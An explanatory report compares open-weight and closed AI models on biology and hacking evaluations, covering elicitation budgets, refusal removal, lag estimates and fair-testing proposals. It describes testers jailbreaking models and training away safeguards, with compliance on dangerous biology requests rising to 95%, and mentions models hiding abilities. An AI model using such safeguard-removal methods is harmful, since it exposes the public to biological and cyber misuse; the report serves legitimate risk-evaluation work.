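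SaferAI also tested biology, with LAB-Bench and BioMysteryBench. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. The article gives no biology scores or budgets. A larger budget doesn't overcome refusals. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that benchmark with it.

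A larger token budget would probably help more on BioMysteryBench than on LAB-Bench. A model can answer most LAB-Bench questions in a few thousand tokens, so raising the limit from 2 million to 50 million should change little. BioMysteryBench problems take repeated rounds of analysis, which is closer to hacking. Larger budgets help with hacking because the model can see whether an attempt worked and try again. Some biology tasks also give this kind of feedback. In ABC-Bench, for example, the model can run its robot script in a simulator. A virology question gives no feedback, so more tokens only let the model reason for longer, though DeepSeek V4 Pro's result in the bede.im trial suggests that this can still help.

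Repeated attempts are another form of budget. Meta counted a hacking task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, but averaged the attempts for biology. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − p)^10. Two models that succeed in 10% and 20% of attempts are 10 points apart when attempts are averaged, but they score 65% and 89% under the best-of-ten rule, a gap of 24 points. Two models that succeed in 30% and 50% of attempts are 20 points apart when attempts are averaged but only 3 points apart under best-of-ten, because both almost always succeed at least once.

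A hacker can tell at once which of a model's ten attempts worked, so best-of-ten scoring suits hacking. Someone using a model's laboratory protocols can't tell right away, so the average score suits those. A best-of-ten score for an open model shouldn't be compared with an average score for a closed one, even if both models answered the same questions.

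## Does extra training of the open model make the comparison fairer?

A tester can give a model better prompts and a larger budget without changing its parameters. The tester can also train an open model further before the test, which removes some of its shortfall. Whether this makes the comparison fairer depends on what the tester does to the other models.

The best-documented case is the study that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI imitated an attacker who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss but could retrain one, with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of one to ten million dollars. That is a large budget for retraining, since training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), or about four million dollars at two dollars an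 hour.

### How OpenAI treated each model

OpenAI tested three versions of the larger gpt-oss model: the released model, one trained not to refuse, and one trained not to refuse and also given further training in biology and web search. The biology training used existing question sets, web-research exercises and laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. The training against refusals cut the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero without lowering the model's GPQA score. For comparison, OpenAI also tested three open models from Chinese developers and the helpful-only version of its closed model o3.

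| Model | Refusals | Extra biology training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | Kept | None |
| gpt-oss with refusals removed | Trained away | None |
| gpt-oss fully trained | Trained away | Yes, with web search |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking (open) | Kept, but worked around on one test | None |
| o3, helpful-only (closed) | Trained away | None |

OpenAI ran four biology tests in-house. In ProtocolQA, adapted from LAB-Bench, and TroubleshootingBench, the model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory protocol. TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished protocols that PhD biologists had followed themselves. Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of know-how that an expert might get only by asking a paper's authors. Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and it was the only one of the four tests in which gpt-oss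 refused many questions.

As released, gpt-oss scored 0 on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. Other models also refused, but OpenAI got around their refusals with jailbreaks and by sampling again when a model declined. The published chart therefore compares the answers an ordinary user gets from gpt-oss with those a persistent user gets from the other models. The 0 doesn't measure gpt-oss's knowledge, because the same model scored above OpenAI's approximate expert baseline of 20% after the full training.

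### What the training achieved

SecureBio tested the models on the questions without images from its four knowledge tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out too late for this part of the testing, so it includes only one rival open model, DeepSeek.

| Test | Fully trained gpt-oss against o3 | Fully trained gpt-oss against other open models as released |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | One point ahead | Level with Kimi K2 |
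| ProtocolQA | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Behind | Level with all three, within noise |
| TroubleshootingBench | Behind | Ahead of all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek with web browsing |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to be meaningful, so the two models did about equally well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model on the same kind of test, perhaps because OpenAI used slightly different versions of gpt-oss in its model card and its study. The trained gpt-oss may also have had an advantage on this test, because Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped OpenAI write both the Tacit Knowledge questions and a set of brainstorming exercises used in the training.

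METR urged OpenAI to train gpt-oss on material closer to the ProtocolQA test, and OpenAI responded by adding the protocols with planted errors to the training. Even after this training, the model scored below the expert baseline of 54%, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. METR also asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran every model again.

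OpenAI attributes most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. This suggests an attacker with far less than a million dollars could get most of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users of open models will probably lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors are a greater concern. However, OpenAI notes that people had already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed.

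OpenAI also tried to raise scores by having several copies of the model answer each question independently and taking the most common answer. This did not help on either Tacit Knowledge or the troubleshooting test. Voting can correct occasional slips by a model that knows the answer, since the slips differ between attempts, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes most of the time. This result suggests that gpt-oss mostly lacked the knowledge it needed, and that using more copies would not have changed the gap.

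### The rival open models got no training

OpenAI acknowledges that it underestimated what the other open models could do in the worst case, because it did not give them the extra training or the same tools. It did not have the capacity to retrain every model.

When a tester gives extra training to only one of two models, the comparison overstates that model's lead by the number of points the other would have gained from the same training. Suppose a new open model scores 60 after training, and an older open model scores 52 as released but would score 58 with the same training. The new model appears to add eight points to what people can already download, but it really adds two.

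The same error affects the comparison between open and closed models. Suppose the older model would have reached 63 instead, and a closed model scores 70. The best measured open score is 60, so the test would put open models ten points behind when the true gap is seven.

For OpenAI's release decision, the unequal training errs on the side of caution. The case for release rested partly on the claim that gpt-oss was only marginally ahead of other open models, and equal training would probably have made its lead smaller. OpenAI also argues that, because it expects most differences in setup to favour gpt-oss, any model that still scores higher really is more capable. In the version of the study published at a 2026 machine-learning conference, OpenAI concluded that the net new harm from the release was limited. The unequal training doesn't weaken that conclusion, but it does weaken any claim,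 based on the same figures, about how far open models in general trailed closed ones.

The fairest comparison in the study is between gpt-oss as released, without browsing, and the other open models as released. On most of the tests, at least one of the others matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The exception is TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss scored higher than all three other models both before and after the extra training. On the other tests, much of the trained model's small lead probably came from the training and tools that the others didn't get.

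On SecureBio's tests the error is probably smaller. DeepSeek had web browsing there, and the questions rarely trigger refusals, so it already had most of what had helped gpt-oss. But gpt-oss had also been trained at length on web research, and its lead of 3 to 5 points is small enough that a modest gain for DeepSeek from similar training could erase it. OpenAI tried to estimate what browsing could add to a rival by including Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently based on DeepSeek R1. It is a reasonable stand-in for one rival, but nobody outside Perplexity knows exactly how R1 was changed.

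OpenAI warns that a series of open releases could push capabilities to a dangerous level even if no single release makes a clear difference. A developer who compared each new model only with the best existing open model would approve every release in such a series, so OpenAI also looks at the absolute level of capability.

### o3 got no biology training either

Only gpt-oss had extra training in biology, so o3's remaining lead on three of the four in-house tests is convincing. The tie on SecureBio's tests is harder to interpret, because o3 would have led by four points if the same training had raised its score by four.

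OpenAI treated one closed model the same way as gpt-oss, though for a different reason. It had cut the biology in gpt-oss's original training data roughly in half and wanted to know whether this had weakened the model. So it took o4-mini, a smaller closed model that matched gpt-oss on general tests and whose biology data had not been cut, and trained away its refusals with the same mixture of data. The two models then scored about the same in biology, so equal treatment produced no gap in this one case. The result doesn't settle how much o3 would have gained, since o3 was stronger and might have gained more or less than o4-mini.

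An untrained o3 still suits the release decision, because members of the public can't retrain it.

The choice of o3 also affects the result. In July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI began treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" capability in biology, so o3 was no longer its strongest closed system in this field. The study doesn't compare gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent and therefore can't show the gap between gpt-oss and the strongest closed models at the time. By OpenAI's classification, that gap was larger than the gap to o3.

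Readers also can't tell how close "below o3" is to dangerous. METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, and OpenAI had found that it scored above expert level on three of four biology tests. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High capability in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR deliberately limited its review to changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days with data it could obtain. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including five of the seven on bringing out more of the model's capabilities but only two of the six on additional tests.

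### The same treatment for ten older models

For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the research group FAR.AI did treat a set of open models alike. It tested five Llama 3 models from Meta (1 to 405 billion parameters) and five Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba (0.5 to 72 billion) before and after removing their safeguards. It gave none of them extra training to improve their biology skills.

FAR.AI multiplied each model's compliance by its accuracy. It measured compliance on 283 dangerous biology requests and accuracy on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to hazardous work. The WMDP questions are themselves benign. FAR.AI took each model's most probable option as its answer, so a model that would have refused still got an accuracy score.

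The Llama models' accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from below 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. If every altered model had reached 95%, the smallest would score 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 and the largest 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81, while most of the originals scored below 0.05. Removing safeguards therefore makes a bigger difference in larger models, and FAR.AI saw the same pattern in the Qwen models.

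This growth mostly reflects how much the larger models know. Their safeguards were not easier to remove, and scores with safeguards on were near zero at every size. The one clear exception was the Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which, as released, complied with many more dangerous requests.

The measure also gives credit for guessing. A model that never refused and picked at random among the four options would score 0.25. After a standard correction for guessing, 55% accuracy becomes 40% and 85% becomes 80%. The largest model's corrected score is therefore about twice the smallest's, a bigger difference than in the raw scores.

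The most useful result for comparing open and closed models is that accuracy stayed the same. If a test's questions sound harmless, an open model's score as released is probably close to its score with refusals removed. But if the test contains overtly dangerous requests, the score as released can be almost useless as a measure of ability, as OpenAI found with Gryphon Free Response.

Extra training can also damage a model. One of FAR.AI's two methods for removing safeguards lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other method had little effect on quality. The multiple-choice test did not clearly show the damage, so a tester who checks a retrained model only on multiple-choice questions may miss it and underestimate the open model. OpenAI's check, on GPQA, was also multiple-choice, but gpt-oss improved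 greatly on long written answers after its training, so serious damage is unlikely in that case.

FAR.AI's results have several limitations. FAR.AI studied only two families of models, both from 2024, and their safeguards were fairly simple. It could apply only one of its two methods to the largest Llama model. Another AI model wrote the dangerous requests, and FAR.AI acknowledges that its measure overestimates the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than benign ones. The WMDP test also leaves little room for improvement above 85%, so it would not distinguish well between today's open models.

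### Thirteen open models in 2026, none of them retrained

No published study from 2026 appears to have given several open models the same extra biology training. One reason may be cost, since spending OpenAI's budget on each of 13 models would cost between $13 million and $130 million in total. Another may be the lack of an established method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats testing under malicious retraining as necessary for any worst-case assessment of an open model, but finds it unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that there is little research on safety tools made for open models.

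The closest evidence is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 with the company's first open model, Beam. Reflection AI ran Beam and 12 other open models on SecureBio's tests under the same conditions: each developer's recommended settings, the highest reasoning effort, the same limit on answer length and three full runs. It tested the models as released and included no closed model in the biology comparison.

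| Test | Best open model | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 48.5% |
| World Class Bio | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 37.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Beam, 61.0% | 61.0% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment design | GLM-5.2, Inkling 1T and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 100% | 82.1% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA-screening task | Kimi K3, 46.2% | 27.9% |

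The best open model changes from test to test, so a tester who can retrain only one has to guess which one a misuser would choose. The choice of model makes a bigger difference than retraining did in OpenAI's study. Beam trails the leader by 10 points or more on four of the six tests, while the retrained gpt-oss led DeepSeek by 3 to 5 points. Newer models also overtake older ones quickly. In Meta's test, gpt-oss scored 40.7% on text-only virology questions, about 16 points below GLM-5.2, which came out ten months later. Meta used a slightly smaller set of the questions.

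Reflection AI's refusal figures suggest that equal retraining would change scores more on some tests than on others. On World Class Bio, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, the second-highest rate of the 13 models, and its score rose by only about two points when Reflection AI left the refusals out. On SecureBio's set of dangerous prompts, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss 61.3%, while none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. A test built from such prompts would make those three models look weaker than they are, and retraining all 13 to comply would probably raise the three models' scores the most.

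Reflection AI also gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a known pandemic virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, but nobody carried them out. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

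Both models kept their trained refusals, so the trial can't show how much a retrained Beam would have helped. If Beam's refusals held its users back, removing those refusals could have raised the scores, and the same is true to a lesser extent of Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, eight of them with the more permissive model, so many of them may have needed more than a model that doesn't refuse.

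## How far behind are open models in biology, and how solid are the estimates?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the lag for biology alone. The published estimates run from about three to ten months and cover general capability or hacking, but people quote them for biology too. SecureBio, for example, put the closed models' lead at around four months without showing how it got the figure. Epoch AI had found the same lag for general capability that spring, so SecureBio may have borrowed the number.

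### The published lags

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch AI had previously found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

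Averaging the lag over every day gives a longer estimate than measuring it only when a matching open model comes out. Suppose an open model matches a four-month-old closed model on the day it comes out, and nobody releases a better open model for two months. The daily lag grows from four months to six and averages five.

The definition of a match has a bigger effect. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. Under the 5% rule, noisier data shorten the estimated lag because a closed model's lead is harder to establish. A biology index built from a few hundred questions would therefore tend to show a shorter lag than a broad index, even if the true gap were the same.

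Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 lags behind closed models range from 3.4 to just under seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on Artificial Analysis's index. CAISI found it level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, CAISI found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI also found a four-month lag on 70 short hacking tasks, but just under seven months on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. UK AISI warns that its results support no inference about other capabilities. It gave the open models no special tuning, which probably made their lag look slightly too long.

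The longest recent estimate for a single model is CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it found similar to GPT-5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data up to the autumn of 2025 and estimated a gap of four months on Artificial Analysis's index and at most eight on METR's tests of how long a task a model can complete. AISI suggests the two estimates may differ because developers who trail the leaders tune their models more for well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, gives the newest figure, but it covers GLM-5.3 and, again, only hacking.

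| Source and date | Tests | Setup | Lag in months | Any biology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, data to autumn 2025 | General | Outside data | 4 to 8 | Little or none |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Daily average over five months | 4, or 6 with a stricter match | Probably a little |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's servers, equal budgets | 8 | A little, within science |
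| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2, release to release | 3.4 | A little, within science |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 as downloaded, closed models' filters off | 6 | A little, within science |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, no special tuning | 4 to 7 | None |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 | None |

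The estimates of how far open models lag in general capability are already old. The newest one in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, is from May. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch AI's index in the spring, when open models trailed by an average of eight points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so the top closed score has since risen by 15 points, nearly twice that gap.

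Government tests of the newest open models don't supply the missing data on biology. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* puts Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models in hacking, but doesn't give a lag in months. CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 also dealt with hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

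### A rough lag from biology tests

The best data for estimating how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology come from SecureBio's *Trends in Biology* dashboard. It covers nine companies over more than three years, and SecureBio runs every model in the same configuration. The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, calculated the same way as Epoch AI's own index. Anyone could calculate a lag from such an index, but SecureBio did not give one when it launched the dashboard.

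AISI's report has a good deal of biology data, but it names no models and doesn't separate open from closed, so it shows how fast the best models improved but not how far open models trail them. On more than 280 open-ended biology questions, PhD-level experts scored 38%. The best models scored 40% lower than the experts in 2022 and 60% higher in 2025, or roughly 23% and 61%.

Comparing Reflection AI's scores for 13 open models with SecureBio's own scores for closed models on the same tests can give a rough estimate of the lag. The comparison has to exclude the virology test because the open models' scores cover only its text questions.

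| Test | Best open model | Closed model for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Kimi K3 (July 2026), 59.3% | GPT-5.5 (April 2026), 56.2% | Open model ahead of a closed one three months older |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Beam (November 2026), 61.0% | GPT-5.5 (April 2026), 64.7% | Open model behind a closed one more than six months older |
| World Class Bio | Kimi K3 (July 2026), 47.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025), at least 53% | Open model behind a closed one seven months older |

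If no earlier closed model did better than GPT-5.5 in molecular biology, the lag on that test is under three months. On the other two tests, it is more than six or seven months. This spread within a single subject is about as wide as the range of published general estimates.

These comparisons are shaky because Reflection AI and SecureBio tested their models separately, and the differences on the molecular biology and human pathogen tests are under four points. The scores of Anthropic's own models changed by at least as much when it rebuilt its virology test. The World Class Bio comparison is more reliable because the 53% was already calculated by counting every question GPT-5.2 Pro refused as wrong.

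Estimates of the lag also depend on newer closed models being better than older ones, which is often not the case in biology. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.2 Pro had a higher refusal-corrected score than the later GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra improved on some of its knowledge tests but scored lower on molecular biology and World Class Bio. An open model that scored 54% on World Class Bio would have beaten the GPT-5.5 checkpoint from April 2026 but probably trailed a model from the previous December. Its lag would be less than three months or more than seven, depending on which closed model the tester chose.

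### How CAISI turns scores into a date

CAISI's method avoids some of this instability by pooling many tests. It comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model succeeds is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%. For its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

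CAISI then rescales θ so that a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of success, which makes one unit of θ worth about 174 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times as high. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

To convert points to months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It fits one straight line through the American models that set a record on release, starting with OpenAI's o1, and another through the Chinese record-setters. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or between an open model and the American model that had the same ability earlier. V4 Pro's 800 points put it about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

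The method works even when the models haven't all taken every test. CAISI, for example, estimated V4 Pro's score on one hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks. But the method gives each model a single ability estimate for all subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro overall, and led it by 60% to 44% on PortBench. On FrontierScience, the science olympiad problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 72%. Judged on that test alone, V4 Pro would be level with a model less than three months older, but the scores have errors of about three points either way, so the test is weak evidence.

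Science counts for a fifth of CAISI's estimate, so even if a third of the science questions were about biology, biology would carry only about 7% of the weight. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag would barely change whether an open model matched the frontier in biology or was two years behind it.

### What an error in a score costs in months

CAISI's scale can convert the score a model loses through poor elicitation into months of lag. Suppose better prompts or tools would have raised an open model's score from 50% to 60%. That would raise its odds of success from 1 to 1.5, a gain of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points on the scale. The American frontier gained roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 57 a month, so poor elicitation would have made the estimated lag a little over one month too long.

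| Change in score | Points on CAISI's scale | Months at 57 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 70 | 1.2 |
| 80% to 90% | 141 | 2.5 |
| 90% to 92% | 43 | 0.7 |
| 95% to 97% | 92 | 1.6 |

By comparison, the statistical uncertainty that CAISI gives for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, converts to half a month. Small differences between test runs can matter about as much. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on the hacking test ExploitBench in its July assessment, and UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% in the same month, a gap of three percentage points that also converts to about half a month.

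The conversion in the table is a minimum because it treats all tasks in a test as equally hard. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, and a small gain in ability changes results only on tasks near the model's level. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 34 percentage points on PortBench. If the overall difference of 460 points between the two models applies there, ten percentage points correspond to about 135 points, or more than two months.

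The frontier's pace isn't steady either. It gained about 200 points in the six months after GPT-5, reaching 999 with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and 260 more in the next eleven weeks. A 70-point error therefore shifts the estimated lag by two months at the slower pace and three weeks at the faster one.

Virology scores rise much more slowly, so the same error distorts the estimated lag far more. The best closed score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose by about 17 points in the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or less than one point a month. At this pace, a ten-point elicitation error equals about eleven months of progress, compared with one to two and a half months on CAISI's broad set of tests.

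Even small choices in the test setup can therefore change the estimated lag. The virology score of Meta's model varied by 3.8 points across the six prompts Meta tried. The closed frontier takes four months to improve that much, which is as long as the general lag Epoch AI estimates. A four-month lag in virology could come entirely from a badly chosen prompt, while a four-month lag on CAISI's scale would need a much larger mistake. For virology, it is therefore safer to report the gap in percentage points and describe the setup.

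### When the scores bunch at the top

Converting scores into months of lag is unreliable near 100%. GPQA Diamond is the clearest case, because CAISI's scores for the leading models all fall between 90% and 96%. GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% and V4 Pro 90.4%, a difference of about 140 points on CAISI's scale, or two and a half months. But each score has a standard error of around two percentage points, which corresponds to one or two months near the top of the test, so the lag estimated from GPQA alone could be anything from zero to about five months. GLM-5.2 scored half a percentage point higher than the closed Claude Opus 4.8, which would make its lag negative.

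When models reach the maximum score on a test, the gap between open and closed models usually looks smaller than it is. This has already happened on the DNA-fragment part of ABC-Bench, where three open models scored 100%, so no closed model can score higher.

CAISI's method partly limits the influence of tests that are too easy for a model. Under the formula, the information a question carries about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.08 at p = 0.91, so each GPQA question counts for about a third as much as one the model has an even chance of getting right. The fitted ability therefore depends mostly on the harder tests. Averaging percentages across tests does not reduce the weight of easy questions in this way.

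The best score on the virology test is about 61%, which leaves room for higher scores. The three tests in the table of biology results also leave room, since no open model has scored above 61% on any of them.

### Questions the models may have seen

DeepSeek and CAISI disagree about how far V4 Pro lagged. By DeepSeek's data, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put the lag at eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

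One explanation is that V4 Pro's training data included questions from public tests, or that DeepSeek kept adjusting the model until it did well on those tests. Two of the tests in CAISI's evaluation were not public, and V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6 on both, by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test. The two models were within two points of each other on GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience, which are public, and V4 Pro was ahead on all three mathematics tests, which are also public.

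Another possible explanation is the kind of task. The non-public tests involve long programming work and unfamiliar puzzles, and open models may be weaker at these. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CAISI's hacking challenges, which are public. CAISI's data can't separate the two explanations.

A wider comparison, *How far behind are open models*, finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models lag by roughly eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks and four to six on the nine public ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that this difference affects its own index, and thinks its four-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

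Biosecurity tests are probably less exposed to training aimed at raising scores. Three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests are not public, according to its *2025 in Review*, and developers have little reason to train for high scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. The exception is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Ho and Berg list among the publicly described benchmarks that developers use most often for biological risk. SecureBio has since written a version that is harder to answer by shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both, which suggests that shortcuts added little to its original score. Testing GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on both versions would show whether the same is true of open models.

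Open models trail by more on SecureBio's non-public human pathogens and World Class Bio tests than the general estimates suggest, as expected if they were weaker on private tests in biology too. But Kimi K3 was ahead of GPT-5.5 on the molecular biology test, which is also non-public, so the pattern holds only partly at best.

### Which estimates would hold up under another setup?

The estimate of how far open models lag in hacking looks the most solid, for models released up to June 2026. UK AISI and CAISI used different tasks and both found GLM-5.2 to be four months behind. On longer exercises, UK AISI's estimate rose only to seven months.

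CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro is eight months behind would also hold under most changes to the test setup. To cut the gap to four months, better elicitation would have to add about 230 points, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 79% across all the tests. Unequal budgets could have that much effect, since a larger budget raised GLM-5.2's score by about 300 points in SaferAI's hacking test, but CAISI gave every model the same budget.

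The general lag is more sensitive to which tests go into it. GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months on one set and six on another, and Epoch AI's own estimate changes from four months to six depending on how it defines a match. Developers of closed models sometimes withhold their best models, which Epoch AI mentions as a second reason why its estimate may be too short. The lag depends on when a closed model first reached the open model's level, so a stronger unreleased model doesn't change it by itself. But if a developer had a model at that level months before releasing it, the true lag is longer by those months.

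In biology, the way models are tested and scored can change whether open or closed models appear to be ahead. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, describes a RAND study and singles out the open model GLM-5.1 as the most successful at the tasks. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, and the researchers didn't try to get around the refusals. Counting those refusals as failures would put an open model ahead of Anthropic's best, though the study gives little information about what Anthropic's models could have done. Kimi K3's three-point lead over GPT-5.5 in molecular biology could also disappear, because a different prompt or test pipeline can add well over three points.

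Of the biology results, the one on World Class Bio is the least likely to reverse. Kimi K3 would need five more points to reach the lowest score GPT-5.2 Pro could have got, and 15 to reach its refusal-corrected score. In Meta's tests, different prompts changed scores by about five points at most. Extra training or a search tool might add more, but the gap would close only if GPT-5.2 Pro went without them.

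## How could the two be tested on equal terms?

Testers can't put an open and a closed model in identical conditions, because anyone can retrain the open one and only the developer can retrain the closed one. But they can prepare both models in the same few ways and publish every score, so that readers can compare the two scores that fit their question. Seven steps would bring the tests close to equal terms.

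| Step | Bias it removes | Cost | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the quantity sought | Readers mistaking one kind of score for another | Almost none | Tests that measure the wrong skill |
| Test each model in several matched setups and publish them all | Gaps that come from preparing the models differently | Several times as many runs, and the closed developer's help | Outsiders can't retrain a closed model |
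| Publish refusal rates by source, with bounds | Refusals that look like ignorance | Reading transcripts | A model that refuses nearly everything |
| Fix the tools and show score against budget | Unequal tools, or a budget that happens to suit one model | Paying for the largest budget | A shared scaffold may still suit one model better |
| Give several open models the same extra elicitation | Weak elicitation, or a poor choice of open model | Computing time, and altered models that need guarding | Better techniques that appear later |
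| Add harmless stand-in tasks | Missing scores where the closed model refuses | Writing and checking the tasks | Hazardous skill that differs from ordinary skill |
| Fix the list of tests in advance and record versions and dates | Testers choosing tests that favour one side | Keeping tests that turn out too easy | Questions the models saw in training |

### One question, several setups

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a test. A one-sentence definition is enough if it names the user and the safeguards, for example "how much more a novice could get from this download than from the closed models on sale".

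The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates tests of maximal capability from tests of what a model will do with its safeguards on. The Forum is an industry body for leading developers. Its distinction works well for comparing open and closed models if testers apply both kinds of test to both.

Testing three versions of each model would answer most questions: the public version, one without refusals, and one without refusals that has also had extra biology training. This gives six scores and three like-for-like comparisons between the open and closed models. The gap between the open model with extra training and the public closed model after persistent prompting is also worth publishing, because those are the options a misuser actually has.

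Even with the developer's help, an outside tester can usually obtain only five of the six scores, because the score for the closed model with extra biology training is missing. Testers should leave that score blank, since using the helpful-only score instead would make the closed model look weaker than it might be.

### When can testers stop?

Shah and colleagues note that no clear boundary marks enough elicitation. Official and industry guidance mostly answers the question by pointing to the attacker.

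The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code commits signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art, including fine-tuning where appropriate. This elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could do, and must also match the tools and scaffolds that people are expected to use with the model.

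The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) bases testing effort on what realistic adversaries could achieve. It recommends leaving a margin for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time. *The Elicitation Game* supports that caution, reporting many cases in which people drew hidden abilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release.

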